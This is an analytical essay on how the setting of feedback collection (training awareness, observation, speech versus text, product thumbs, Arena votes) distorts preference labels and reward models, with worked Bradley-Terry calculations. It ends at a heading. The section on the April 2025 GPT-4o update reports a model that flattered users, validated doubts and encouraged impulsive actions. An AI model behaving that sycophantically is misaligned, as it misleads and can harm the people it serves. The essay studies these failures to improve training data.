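Knowing what a choice is for can change it, even with no interviewer present. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have tested this in a series of experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total, even though they would earn more by accepting any positive offer.

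*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two of the experiments in detail. In the first, 213 people responded to 24 offers to split $10. The participant's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. Half of the offers supposedly came from another person and half from an AI.

The researchers randomly assigned 110 participants to be told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. On every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would be used for training. The other 103 saw no webcam picture and were told nothing about training.

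People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01). The test result corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations in people's acceptance rates. The two groups accepted fair offers about equally often.

Participants may have rejected unfair offers for their own later benefit, since they expected to face the AI again for higher stakes. The second experiment therefore added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI. Both training groups again rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001). The differences were larger than in the first experiment, at roughly 0.62 standard deviations for people who would face the AI and 0.69 for those who would not. Self-interest in the later session cannot explain the result for the latter group. Both training groups also accepted slightly fewer fair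 offers, probably because they rejected more offers of $4.

Participants lost very little money by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. If each amount came up equally often, rejecting every unfair offer reduced a person's expected bonus of 17.5 cents by about 5 cents. A WashU news report, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, describes the cost of fairness as "a few bucks", far more than participants risked in these two experiments. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes might weaken the effect.

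Only the training groups saw the webcam picture, so their behaviour might have changed because they felt watched and not because they wanted to teach the AI something. Early experiments suggested that pictures of eyes made people more generous, but two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues in 2017 found no overall increase, which makes the first explanation less likely. A control group with a webcam and no mention of training would have tested it directly.

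Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same shift towards fairness across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. They also invited people back to play and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained an AI earlier continued to reject more unfair offers than those who had not.

The researchers interpret this as a habit, but people might also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices, or the first session might have changed their view of what counts as a fair offer. In any of these cases, a setting can keep affecting people's choices after they leave it. An annotator who has spent a week on a safety project may bring its standards to the next job. If each annotator in an experiment works under one setting and then another, habits from the first could carry over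 and make the settings seem more alike than they are, a problem that comparing separate groups avoids.

### Why people changed their choices

In the 2024 study, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested to WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by changing the AI's role. Some participants learned that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make in a later session. Accepting low offers would earn them money immediately and again later, when the AI had learned to accept low offers from its trainers. Across three experiments, people training the AI still rejected unfair offers.

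The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. The result is good evidence that people weren't calculating how to make money, but weaker evidence that they relied on intuition, because someone could decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair offers even when that loses them money.

Another possibility is that people apply different rules of fairness to machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 2,658 people in Britain and the United States rated how socially appropriate various actions were. The researchers wanted to know what participants believed the shared norm to be, so they offered a bonus for giving the most common rating. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person.

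That norm cannot explain the training effect, because Treiman and colleagues had everyone play against both human and AI partners, and participants in the 2023 experiments treated offers from the two about the same. The norm does suggest that annotators might judge a sentence more harshly if they knew an AI had written it.

The most recent experiments indicate that a brief notice about AI training may have no effect. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants choose whether to take part in training and whether to read how their data would be used. Most agreed to take part but did not read the explanation, and they played much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a longer explanation had about the same effect as a short one.

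But the readers had chosen to read, so they may already have cared more about fairness or about AI. Randomly assigning some people to read the explanation, and checking that they did, would show whether reading it made the difference. Either way, a dataset can mix choices from people who know and care what they are training with choices from people who clicked past the notice. Paid annotators who have studied long guidelines probably resemble the readers, and chatbot users who clicked "accept" months ago probably resemble the others.

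Knowing the purpose can also change who contributes. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studied photographers on the image site Unsplash after it released some of their pictures for commercial AI use. Affected photographers left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded fewer new pictures. If annotators who object to a project leave it, the remaining labels will come from people more comfortable with its aims, even if nobody changes their judgment.

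### Distortion or instruction

Treiman and colleagues treat the change in behaviour as a problem for developers, because an AI trained on these choices will learn a misleading picture of how people normally act. This error is serious if the AI has to predict behaviour. For example, an AI that bargains for someone could lose them money by rejecting offers they would have accepted.

But chatbot developers usually want to know how a model should behave, and the choices people make when teaching a model may be better evidence of that than the choices they make for themselves. A user might enjoy a flattering answer about their business plan and still think that a chatbot used by millions should give honest answers. If so, telling annotators what their labels are for would bring the labels closer to what the developer wants.

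This argument depends on people having good aims for the AI, and people's aims differ. In 2016, Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its launch because Twitter users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages. Even well-meaning annotators disagree about what is fair in cases more complicated than splitting $10, such as allocating donated kidneys.

Teaching can also lead people to exaggerate. Suppose an annotator thinks the ideal answer to a question is 200 words long but knows that the chatbot usually writes 400. The screen shows one response of 100 words and another of 250, otherwise equally good. The annotator prefers the longer one, which is closer to 200, but might choose the shorter one to push the chatbot toward shorter answers. A reward model trained on such choices would learn that 100 words are better than 250, and the chatbot could end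 up too terse even for this annotator. The ultimatum game experiments do not test for this kind of exaggeration.

In Coyne's terms, the change is harmful when annotators are supposed to provide evidence, for instance about how users react to an answer. It is legitimate when they have authority to decide for the public, as long as they represent the public and know they have that role. A developer that combines labels from informed annotators with clicks from uninformed users mixes the two roles without saying how much weight each should have.

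The experiments are also very different from preference labelling. Players in the ultimatum game gave up their own money to reject an offer, whereas annotators usually lose nothing by choosing one text over another. The game also gave players an obvious lesson to teach the AI, which was fairness. An annotator comparing two explanations of photosynthesis may have no particular lesson to teach, though knowing that the choice will train an AI might lead them to take more care.

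### Monitored and named annotators

There appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigned annotators to give preference labels anonymously or under their own names, or with or without a supervisor watching. These conditions are easy to change, and companies that employ annotators probably vary them all the time, but any internal comparisons are private.

Psychological research on accountability suggests that an observer's effect on annotators would depend on what they know about the observer. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people who expect to justify a judgment tend to adopt the audience's view when they know it. When they don't know it, they are more likely to think carefully and consider objections, especially if the audience is interested in how they reached the judgment.

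A reviewer could therefore improve labels or distort them. Annotators who have been corrected by the same lead for months know what that lead likes and can choose labels to match. If the reviewer changes each week and annotators must explain which facts they checked, they are less able to match a reviewer's preferences and have more reason to read closely.

An experiment could test whether being watched makes annotators more careful or makes them conform to a reviewer's tastes. It would randomly assign annotators to three groups: one works anonymously, one has its labels checked by a reviewer whose tastes are unknown, and one has them checked by a reviewer who has told the annotators that shorter answers are usually better. All three would judge the same pairs of responses, some with a clear factual error in one response and others that differ mainly in length. If being watched makes annotators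 careful, both reviewed groups should catch more errors than the anonymous one. If it makes them conform, the group told the reviewer's preference should choose short answers more often than the other reviewed group. Annotators might also treat the stated preference as an instruction, so a fourth group would need to receive the same advice and work anonymously.

Such a test would be affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 55% to 60% in how often annotators choose short answers, each group would need about 1,530 independent labels. If each person judged 20 pairs and labels from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, that would take about 220 people per group. Each annotator would have to deal with the reviewer individually, because if one lead handled the whole group, the test could not separate the effect of that lead's habits from the effect of being watched.

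## Text, speech and feedback inside a product

A mode effect is a setting effect caused by the channel people use to answer, such as the telephone or the web. Changing the channel usually changes other conditions too. A telephone survey adds an interviewer, and a thumbs-up button reaches people who are using a chatbot for their own tasks. Researchers can separate the effects of some of these conditions in experiments, but rarely in product data.

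### Telephone and web surveys

Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* describes a 2014 experiment by the American polling organisation. Pew took people who normally answered its surveys online and randomly assigned half of them to a telephone interviewer. The experiment had 1,494 telephone respondents and 1,509 web respondents. Across 60 questions, the two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 18.

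| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62% | 44% |
| Very satisfied with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |
| Attends religious services at least once a week | 32% | 31% |
| Anti-terrorism policies restrict civil liberties too much | 50% | 51% |

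The average somewhat overstates the typical effect because, for each question, Pew compared either a commonly reported answer or the answer with the largest gap, whichever differed more. Chance also contributes, since two groups of this size would differ by about 1.5 points on an evenly split question even if the mode had no effect.

Many of the largest gaps fit social desirability bias, because people gave more flattering accounts of their lives and milder opinions of politicians when speaking to an interviewer. But the mode did not affect everyone equally. Among Republicans and people who leaned Republican, 36% gave Clinton the worst rating by telephone and 53% did so on the web, while Democrats' unfavourable ratings did not differ by mode. By telephone, 50% of White respondents and 71% of Black respondents said there was a lot of discrimination against Black people. On the web, the figures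 were 37% and 86%, so the gap between the two groups was 49 points rather than 21. Changing the mode of annotation could similarly alter how much groups of annotators appear to disagree.

Pew's telephone respondents both listened to the questions and spoke to a person, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) separated the two effects in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*. They randomly assigned iPhone users to an interview by voice or text message, conducted by either a human or an automated system, and analysed the answers of 634 people.

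People rounded fewer numbers in text interviews than in voice interviews, and whether the interviewer was human or automated made no detectable difference. In text, they were also less likely to give the same answer to nearly every question in a series, although that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Text interviews and automated interviewers both led people to disclose more embarrassing information, and the two effects were independent. For example, 46% of people interviewed by text said they had been smokers, compared with 37% of those interviewed by voice.

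Time pressure may explain part of the difference in rounding. The median gap between turns was about 16 seconds in text and 4 seconds in voice, and people in slower text interviews rounded less than those in faster ones. But Schober and colleagues did not assign people to a pace, so the slower respondents may just have been more careful.

### Phone and computer screens

People may give product feedback on a phone, while paid annotators work at a computer. *Effects of Mobile versus PC Web on Survey Response Quality* reports an experiment in which researchers invited 1,390 people to complete a questionnaire on both devices. People on phones were more likely to be multitasking or to have company, but this had little effect on the quality of their answers. They were at least as thoughtful on phones as on computers, and at least as willing to disclose sensitive information.

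They did seem to have trouble moving a small slider to the intended position. Such errors would add noise to slider ratings, which datasets such as PRISM collect, but would have less effect on a choice between two large buttons.

Other research on devices has produced mixed results. *Comparing Data Quality and Response Behavior Between Smartphone, Tablet, and Computer Devices* (Décieux and Sischka, 2024) attributes the differences partly to questionnaires not adapted to mobile screens, and partly to studies that grouped phones with tablets. A survey question is also much shorter than a pair of chatbot responses. Two long responses may not fit side by side on a phone, so an annotator would have to read them one after the other.

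### Reading and listening to the same responses

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether people judge chatbot responses differently when they hear them rather than read them. Developers of speech models often convert text datasets into audio and keep the original preference labels, which assumes that listeners would make the same choices as readers.

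The researchers selected 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and used a speech synthesiser to record the same words. They recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific at $12 an hour and randomly assigned half to read the responses and half to listen. Twelve failed an attention check, which left 94. Each person judged about 20 pairs, so each response received eight to ten ratings in each mode.

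Both groups read the earlier conversation on the screen. They then received the two responses one after the other, in an order balanced across participants. Listeners had to play each recording through once and could then replay it. Everyone rated the responses from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose one or declared a tie. Listeners also rated the sound quality, so the two groups' questions differed slightly.

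| Measure | Reading | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Reliability of one person's rating | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine ratings | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Increase in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in length | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Average gap in ratings when people chose a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |

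Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses, with a maximum of 1. The differences in reliability between modes were not statistically significant, so labels from listening were about as consistent as labels from reading.

Longer responses received higher ratings from both readers and listeners, but the effect was weaker for listeners (p = 0.045). Broukhim and colleagues suggest this is because listeners can't skim a response or see its length at a glance. The evidence for the difference is weak, because its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 3 points. The difference also varied with the voice. In a follow-up on 30 of the prompts, the length effect was 1.8 points with a male voice and 6.7 with a more expressive one, compared with 5.3 for readers of the same prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that switching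 to audio will reduce a preference for length.

The second response scored about 2.6 points higher than the first (p = 0.012), with no detectable difference between modes. The study presented responses one after the other in both modes, which may explain the effect. The second response also won slightly more often in HelpSteer2, though possibly for other reasons.

Listeners chose a winner based on smaller rating differences than readers did. Among those who chose a winner, the median gap was 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers. If a developer converts ratings into preferences and counts gaps below 20 points as ties, about half of the listeners' preferences would become ties, compared with a smaller share of the readers'. The expressive voice produced gaps closer to those of readers, which suggests that a flat synthetic voice accounts for some of the difference.

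### The same winner in 53 of 100 prompts

To compare the two modes, the researchers averaged each response's ratings within each mode and checked which response scored higher. Readers and listeners favoured the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Two groups of readers would also disagree on many close pairs, so this is weaker evidence that mode changes preferences than it appears.

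The researchers measured this ordinary disagreement on 30 prompts by repeatedly splitting the people in one mode into random halves. Two halves picked the same winner only 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners. These halves had just four or five ratings per response, so full-sized groups should agree more often. A rough calculation shows how much more. If the differences in rating between the two responses follow a normal distribution across prompts, and two groups' differences have a correlation of r, then:

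P(same winner) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Agreement of 55% implies that r is about 0.16. Doubling the size of both groups raises it to 2r / (1 + r), or 0.27, which gives 59% agreement. The observed 53% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 63%, which includes 59%, so it is compatible with no mode effect. Ratings were less reliable on those 30 prompts than on the full set, so two groups in the same mode could truly agree more than 59% of the time. Even so, the count of winners is weak evidence by itself.

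A second analysis gives better evidence because it uses the size of each preference and allows for variation between raters. On average, listening shifted the difference between the two responses by 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. But the model fit much better when the shift could vary from prompt to prompt (p < 0.001), and the estimated shifts had a standard deviation of 12.9 points. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, listening moved preferences by more than 13 points in either direction on about a third of the prompts. Some of these shifts would have changed how strongly people preferred a response without changing which one they preferred.

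The most extreme cases suggest why the shifts might go in different directions. One prompt requested "an interesting fact about fishes". Response A gave three facts and B gave one. Readers gave A 82 and B 48, while listeners gave A 58 and B 91. One listener complained that A had gone off course by giving three. In another pair, a film recommendation ended with an invented continuation of the conversation. Readers barely penalised it, perhaps because they could skip the extra text, but listeners gave it 34 and the other response 75.

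These examples are the largest disagreements out of 100, so chance probably exaggerates them. The type of prompt did not significantly predict the effect of mode. The speech was synthetic and read out responses that models had written as text, so responses written to be heard might produce a different pattern. The study also excluded offensive and distressing content.

### Who clicks the thumbs-up button

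Product users choose when to give feedback, whereas a paid annotator has to judge every assigned item. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which tests a statistical correction on simulated data, cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for chatbots in use. The few ratings that arrive need not represent the rest:

odds of a thumbs-up among ratings = odds that a user is satisfied × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users)

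Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied with a response, and 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied users rate it. The developer receives 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive. If every response had these same two rates, the bias would barely affect comparisons between responses, because it would lower all their scores by the same amount.

But the rates can depend on the response. Suppose another response satisfies just as many people but ends with a friendly goodbye, which leads 3% of satisfied users to click. It receives 24 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, or 71% positive. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favour the goodbye even though it didn't satisfy any more people.

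*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper from the developers of a chatbot product, describes a similar problem. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. They also tended to rate only the final answer and not the clarifying question before it. A model trained to predict thumbs-up clicks therefore favoured wordy answers over questions that might have led to a better answer.

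The same developers report that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could predict these ratings fairly well from the type of task, without learning to measure quality. Their reward models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. Predicted thumbs-up rates still ranked successive versions of the chatbot much as the main reward model did. After a failed experiment, they stopped training directly on user signals and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate responses.

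*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains models using the heart reactions that users add to chatbot messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with whether users return to the product. A heart may show that someone enjoyed a message, but a user who receives an accurate correction may see no reason to add one.

Developers can also infer satisfaction from what users write next. *WildReward* (2026) builds a dataset of about 186,000 examples this way and counts a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. It treats negative reactions to safety refusals as noise, because users often object even when the model was right to refuse. An annotator with a written safety policy might label the same refusal as the better response.

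Product users also have little reason to check an answer, and they often asked because they didn't know it. Some tasks reveal errors anyway, as when someone runs a program and it fails. But a false historical date may cause no visible problem, so the user can stay satisfied with it. This may be one reason the OpenAI reward model Sodhi and colleagues examined, which was based on ordinary users, tolerated small errors in confident answers.

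### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case involving product feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

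OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models on several weighted reward signals. The sycophantic update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the sycophancy.

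A change in weights can have this effect even when neither signal changes. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the primary signal and 1.5 points above it on the user signal. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.25 points lower. With equal weights, it is 0.25 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial. Such trials use thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If users give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, they will do so in a trial too, so the trial shared a weakness with one of the training signals.

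This case cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the feedback setting. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI initially thought that each change may have contributed in combination with the others. OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the thumbs data to measure its contribution. Even that would not isolate the effect of the setting, because product users differ from paid annotators in who they are, what they ask and which responses they see, as well as in how they give feedback. The case is still good evidence that feedback which looks useful on its own can contribute to a bad result when combined with other changes.

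### Rating one's own conversation

A more controlled comparison would have different people rate the same responses. Broukhim and colleagues' study allows a limited version of this, because the original PRISM raters had written the prompts, while the readers recruited later were outsiders to the conversations. The readers' ratings were on average 0.4 points higher than the originals, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.82). Listeners' ratings were 7.3 points higher than the originals (p < 0.001).

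This is evidence against the idea that people rate answers to their own questions more generously. But equal averages do not show that the two groups preferred the same responses. If one group scored A at 80 and B at 60 and the other did the opposite, their averages would match. The original participants also came from many countries and took part in a paid study, so they imperfectly represent people using a product.

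*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) tested whether people choose better between sets of search results when the search is their own. Paid assessors submitted searches they had made for personal reasons. Each search's owner and five other assessors then compared two sets of ten results side by side, without being told whose search it was. In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set worse, for instance by swapping highly ranked results with lower ones.

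Owners chose the better set more often than outsiders in all five experiments, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. When the worse set came from a search with one word missing, the researchers calculated that 24 owners could detect the difference as reliably as 43 outsiders. In another experiment, it would have taken the same number of owners as outsiders. Owners probably did better because they knew what they had meant.

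Memory could also have helped owners, because in some experiments the better set was Google's normal top ten, which they might have seen before. The researchers designed one experiment to avoid this by giving both sets the same first result, followed by lower-ranked ones, and owners still did significantly better. However, the researchers relied on Google's own ranking to define the better set, so the study measures agreement with that ranking.

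Chatbot users have the same advantage in judging whether an answer fits their purpose. Unlike an outsider, a user who asks for a short message to their landlord knows the landlord. But knowing the purpose does not help the user judge a claim about tenancy law that they cannot check. Product feedback could therefore be better than paid annotation for judging tone and relevance, but worse for judging accuracy.

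### Public comparison sites

Visitors to public comparison sites such as Arena also write their own prompts. They vote without pay, and no supervisor enforces a written policy. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares preferences from Arena with those in six other datasets, including PRISM, Reddit and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, HH-RLHF.

Their method converts each pair of responses into a list of numbers that represents how the texts differ. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, reduces this list to a few of 32 possible features. An AI model writes a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

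| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

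The researchers compared the datasets more directly by having an AI model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A developer who combines these datasets may therefore train a reward model on contradictory preferences.

The setting may be one reason. Arena visitors who ask for forbidden content want to see it and face no consequences for voting against a refusal, while paid annotators may have instructions to favour safe answers. But the datasets also differ in their annotators and prompts, and people who enjoy provoking chatbots may be more likely to visit Arena. Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

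The responses shown to annotators also affect the results. PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took responses from 21 models, and they often differed in style or in whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these responses differed more in content. Annotators can express a preference about refusals only if some responses are refusals and others aren't, so two datasets can produce different results even when their annotators have the same preferences.

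A researcher could isolate part of the setting by giving paid annotators a fixed set of Arena prompts and responses and randomly assigning them to either Arena's bare voting screen or the same screen with a written safety policy. The difference in how often refusals won would measure the effect of the policy. The experiment would not show how much the choices of Arena's own visitors depend on having written the prompts.

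The preferences on Arena affect both training and evaluation. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and tested whether it could pick safe responses. It scored 8.9%, while guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the votes on 1,000 pairs where people had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tasks. A similar correction to Arena's ranking moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 rating points. A model with a 50-point lead over another would win about 57% of their comparisons.

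## How shifted labels change the reward model

A reward model learns from labels without information about the setting in which people gave them. Some setting effects cancel out with enough labels. Others change which qualities the model learns to reward, and with more labels it estimates the wrong rewards more precisely. Adding the setting to the Bradley–Terry formula helps distinguish the two kinds of effect.

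### Adding the setting to the formula

The standard formula predicts a choice from the difference between two scores. An extended version adds a term t for the setting:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + t)))

The sum r(A) − r(B) + t is the log-odds of choosing A. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and positive log-odds mean a higher chance. The term t can depend on the screen, the time limit or the pair of responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a similar extension for their hypothesis about strained annotators, but replace the setting with the annotator's state.

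Developers normally fit the formula without t, so any part of t that does not average out across the labels ends up in the scores.

### Side preferences

Suppose annotators favour the response on the left, which adds 0.40 to its log-odds of being chosen. Response A is slightly better than B, and its log-odds would be 0.30 without this bias. When A is on the left, its log-odds are 0.70 and annotators choose it 66.8% of the time. When A is on the right, its log-odds are −0.10 and they choose it 47.5% of the time.

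If the developer counterbalances the pair by showing each order equally often, A wins 57.2% of the choices overall. That corresponds to log-odds of about 0.29, so the reward model learns almost exactly the right difference. If A always appeared on the right instead, the reward model would learn that B was better.

The small loss occurs because averaging percentages is not the same as averaging log-odds, and it grows with the position effect. If being on the left added 2.0 to a response's log-odds, annotators would choose A 91% of the time on the left and 15% on the right. The average of 53% gives log-odds of only 0.13, though A is still preferred. A position effect that strong seems unlikely in people. In HelpSteer2, the second response had an advantage of only 0.13, and position may not explain all of it.

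AI judges can have much stronger side preferences. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each AI judge its own term for display order and estimates it together with the scores. This avoids the loss from averaging, because the model accounts for the order before comparing the responses.

### Random clicking

A tedious screen might encourage random clicking. If an annotator judges only a share θ of pairs properly, the model that Liu, Cai and colleagues use gives:

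P(A chosen) = θ × p + (1 − θ) / 2

Here p is the chance that the annotator would choose A after judging the pair properly. If θ is 0.6, a response with true log-odds of 1 is chosen 64% of the time instead of 73%, and the reward model learns log-odds of 0.57. A response with true log-odds of 3 is chosen 77% of the time instead of 95%, and the reward model learns 1.22. Both log-odds shrink, the larger one by more, but the reward model still scores the better response higher in each pair and still learns a larger difference for the stronger preference.

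This protection depends on annotators clicking at random about equally often on all pairs. Suppose A is slightly better than B (log-odds of 0.2) and B is much better than C (log-odds of 2). Annotators judge A against B and B against C properly, but they find A and C tedious to compare and click at random on 80% of those comparisons. A then wins 55% of its comparisons with B and only 58% with C, while B wins 88% with C. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted scores put B above A, because B has more wins in total.

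More labels do help when errors are independent. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They used each small model to select the best of many responses and scored the selected responses with the large model. The largest gain from each small model grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

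The researchers repeated the test with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The gain still grew with more comparisons, although the results followed the predicted curve slightly less closely. Improvement was slow even without noise, because increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of its logarithm only from 2.5 to 3.6.

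### A changed weight on length

The setting can also change how much weight annotators give to a quality of the response, such as its length. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5 in log-odds, but length favours the long one by 0.2 when annotators have plenty of time and by 0.8 when they have to rush and cannot check the content.

Unhurried annotators then choose the short answer with log-odds of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, or about 57% of the time. Rushed annotators choose it with log-odds of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, or about 43% of the time. If a developer mixes labels from both settings, the reward model learns something in between:

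| Share of labels from rushed annotators | Choices won by the short answer | Advantage of the short answer in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| All | 42.6% | −0.30 |

An equal mixture teaches the reward model to be indifferent between the two answers, though neither group of annotators was.

Counterbalancing the answers' screen positions does not remove rushed annotators' bias toward long answers, because the long answer keeps its advantage on either side. The bias also does not make the labels fit the Bradley–Terry formula any worse, because labels from rushed annotators look the same as labels from unhurried people who actually prefer long answers.

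More labels reduce only the random error. With 100 independent labels from rushed annotators, the short answer's share would be about 43%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points, but the share would still be about 43%, not 57%. Annotators under the same team lead may also give similar labels, and the resulting design effect would make the estimate less precise without changing its expected value.

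Testing the reward model on labels set aside from the same project would not reveal the problem either. Those labels come from rushed annotators too, so a reward model that has learned to favour length will predict them well.

The formula also does not determine which weight on length is right. We have good reasons to trust unhurried annotators more to judge accuracy, but rushed annotators might be better at judging which answer suits a reader in a hurry.

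### Wu's label-swapping experiment

To find out how reward models respond to bad labels, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. For each share of swapped pairs, Wu trained a model with 86 million parameters five times and one with 2 billion parameters three times.

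Wu's main measure was the reward margin, which is the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Halving it took swaps in 16.3% of the training pairs for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen response scored higher, fell much more slowly. The smaller model's results were:

| Training pairs swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
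|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu warns that a developer who monitors only accuracy would probably miss 10% corruption. This could matter because, at that level, the model reversed its preference on about one test pair in nine, even though most of the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Two models trained on clean labels might also disagree on some close pairs, so the swaps may not have caused all of these reversals.

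The formula for random clicking predicts much of this pattern. Half of random clicks match what the annotator would have chosen, so swapping 10% of labels has the same effect as random clicking on 20% of pairs. Swapping labels shrinks the score differences but tends to preserve their direction, so the margin falls long before accuracy does. In theory, swapping 25% of labels would halve a small score difference, and that figure lies between Wu's results for the two models.

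As noise made the labels less informative about quality, the smaller reward model's scores followed response length more closely. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. Independent errors may therefore be more harmful in a real reward model than in the formula, at least when the amount of data is fixed.

A statistical test comparing five models trained on corrupted labels with five trained on clean ones detected even 10% corruption. Developers can seldom use this test because they would need labels they already know are clean.

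### Swapping the closest pairs

Wu also swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs, chosen by reward margin. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins preserved most of the signal, but swapping those with the smallest margins removed nearly all of it from both reward models. In the latter case, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as after randomly swapping half of the training labels.

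Wu's result seems worrying because setting effects should be largest on close pairs. But Wu made an extreme change by reversing the label on every pair in the targeted group. A setting that lowers a response's share from 57% to 43% reverses only a minority of the individual labels.

Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels in their experiment, and close pairs were the most likely to change. The reward models still improved with more data because each label remained more likely to favour the better response. Wu's swaps, by contrast, made the labels on close pairs consistently wrong. The experiments used different data and models, but together they suggest that the direction of errors can matter more than their number.

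### Selecting responses with a corrupted reward model

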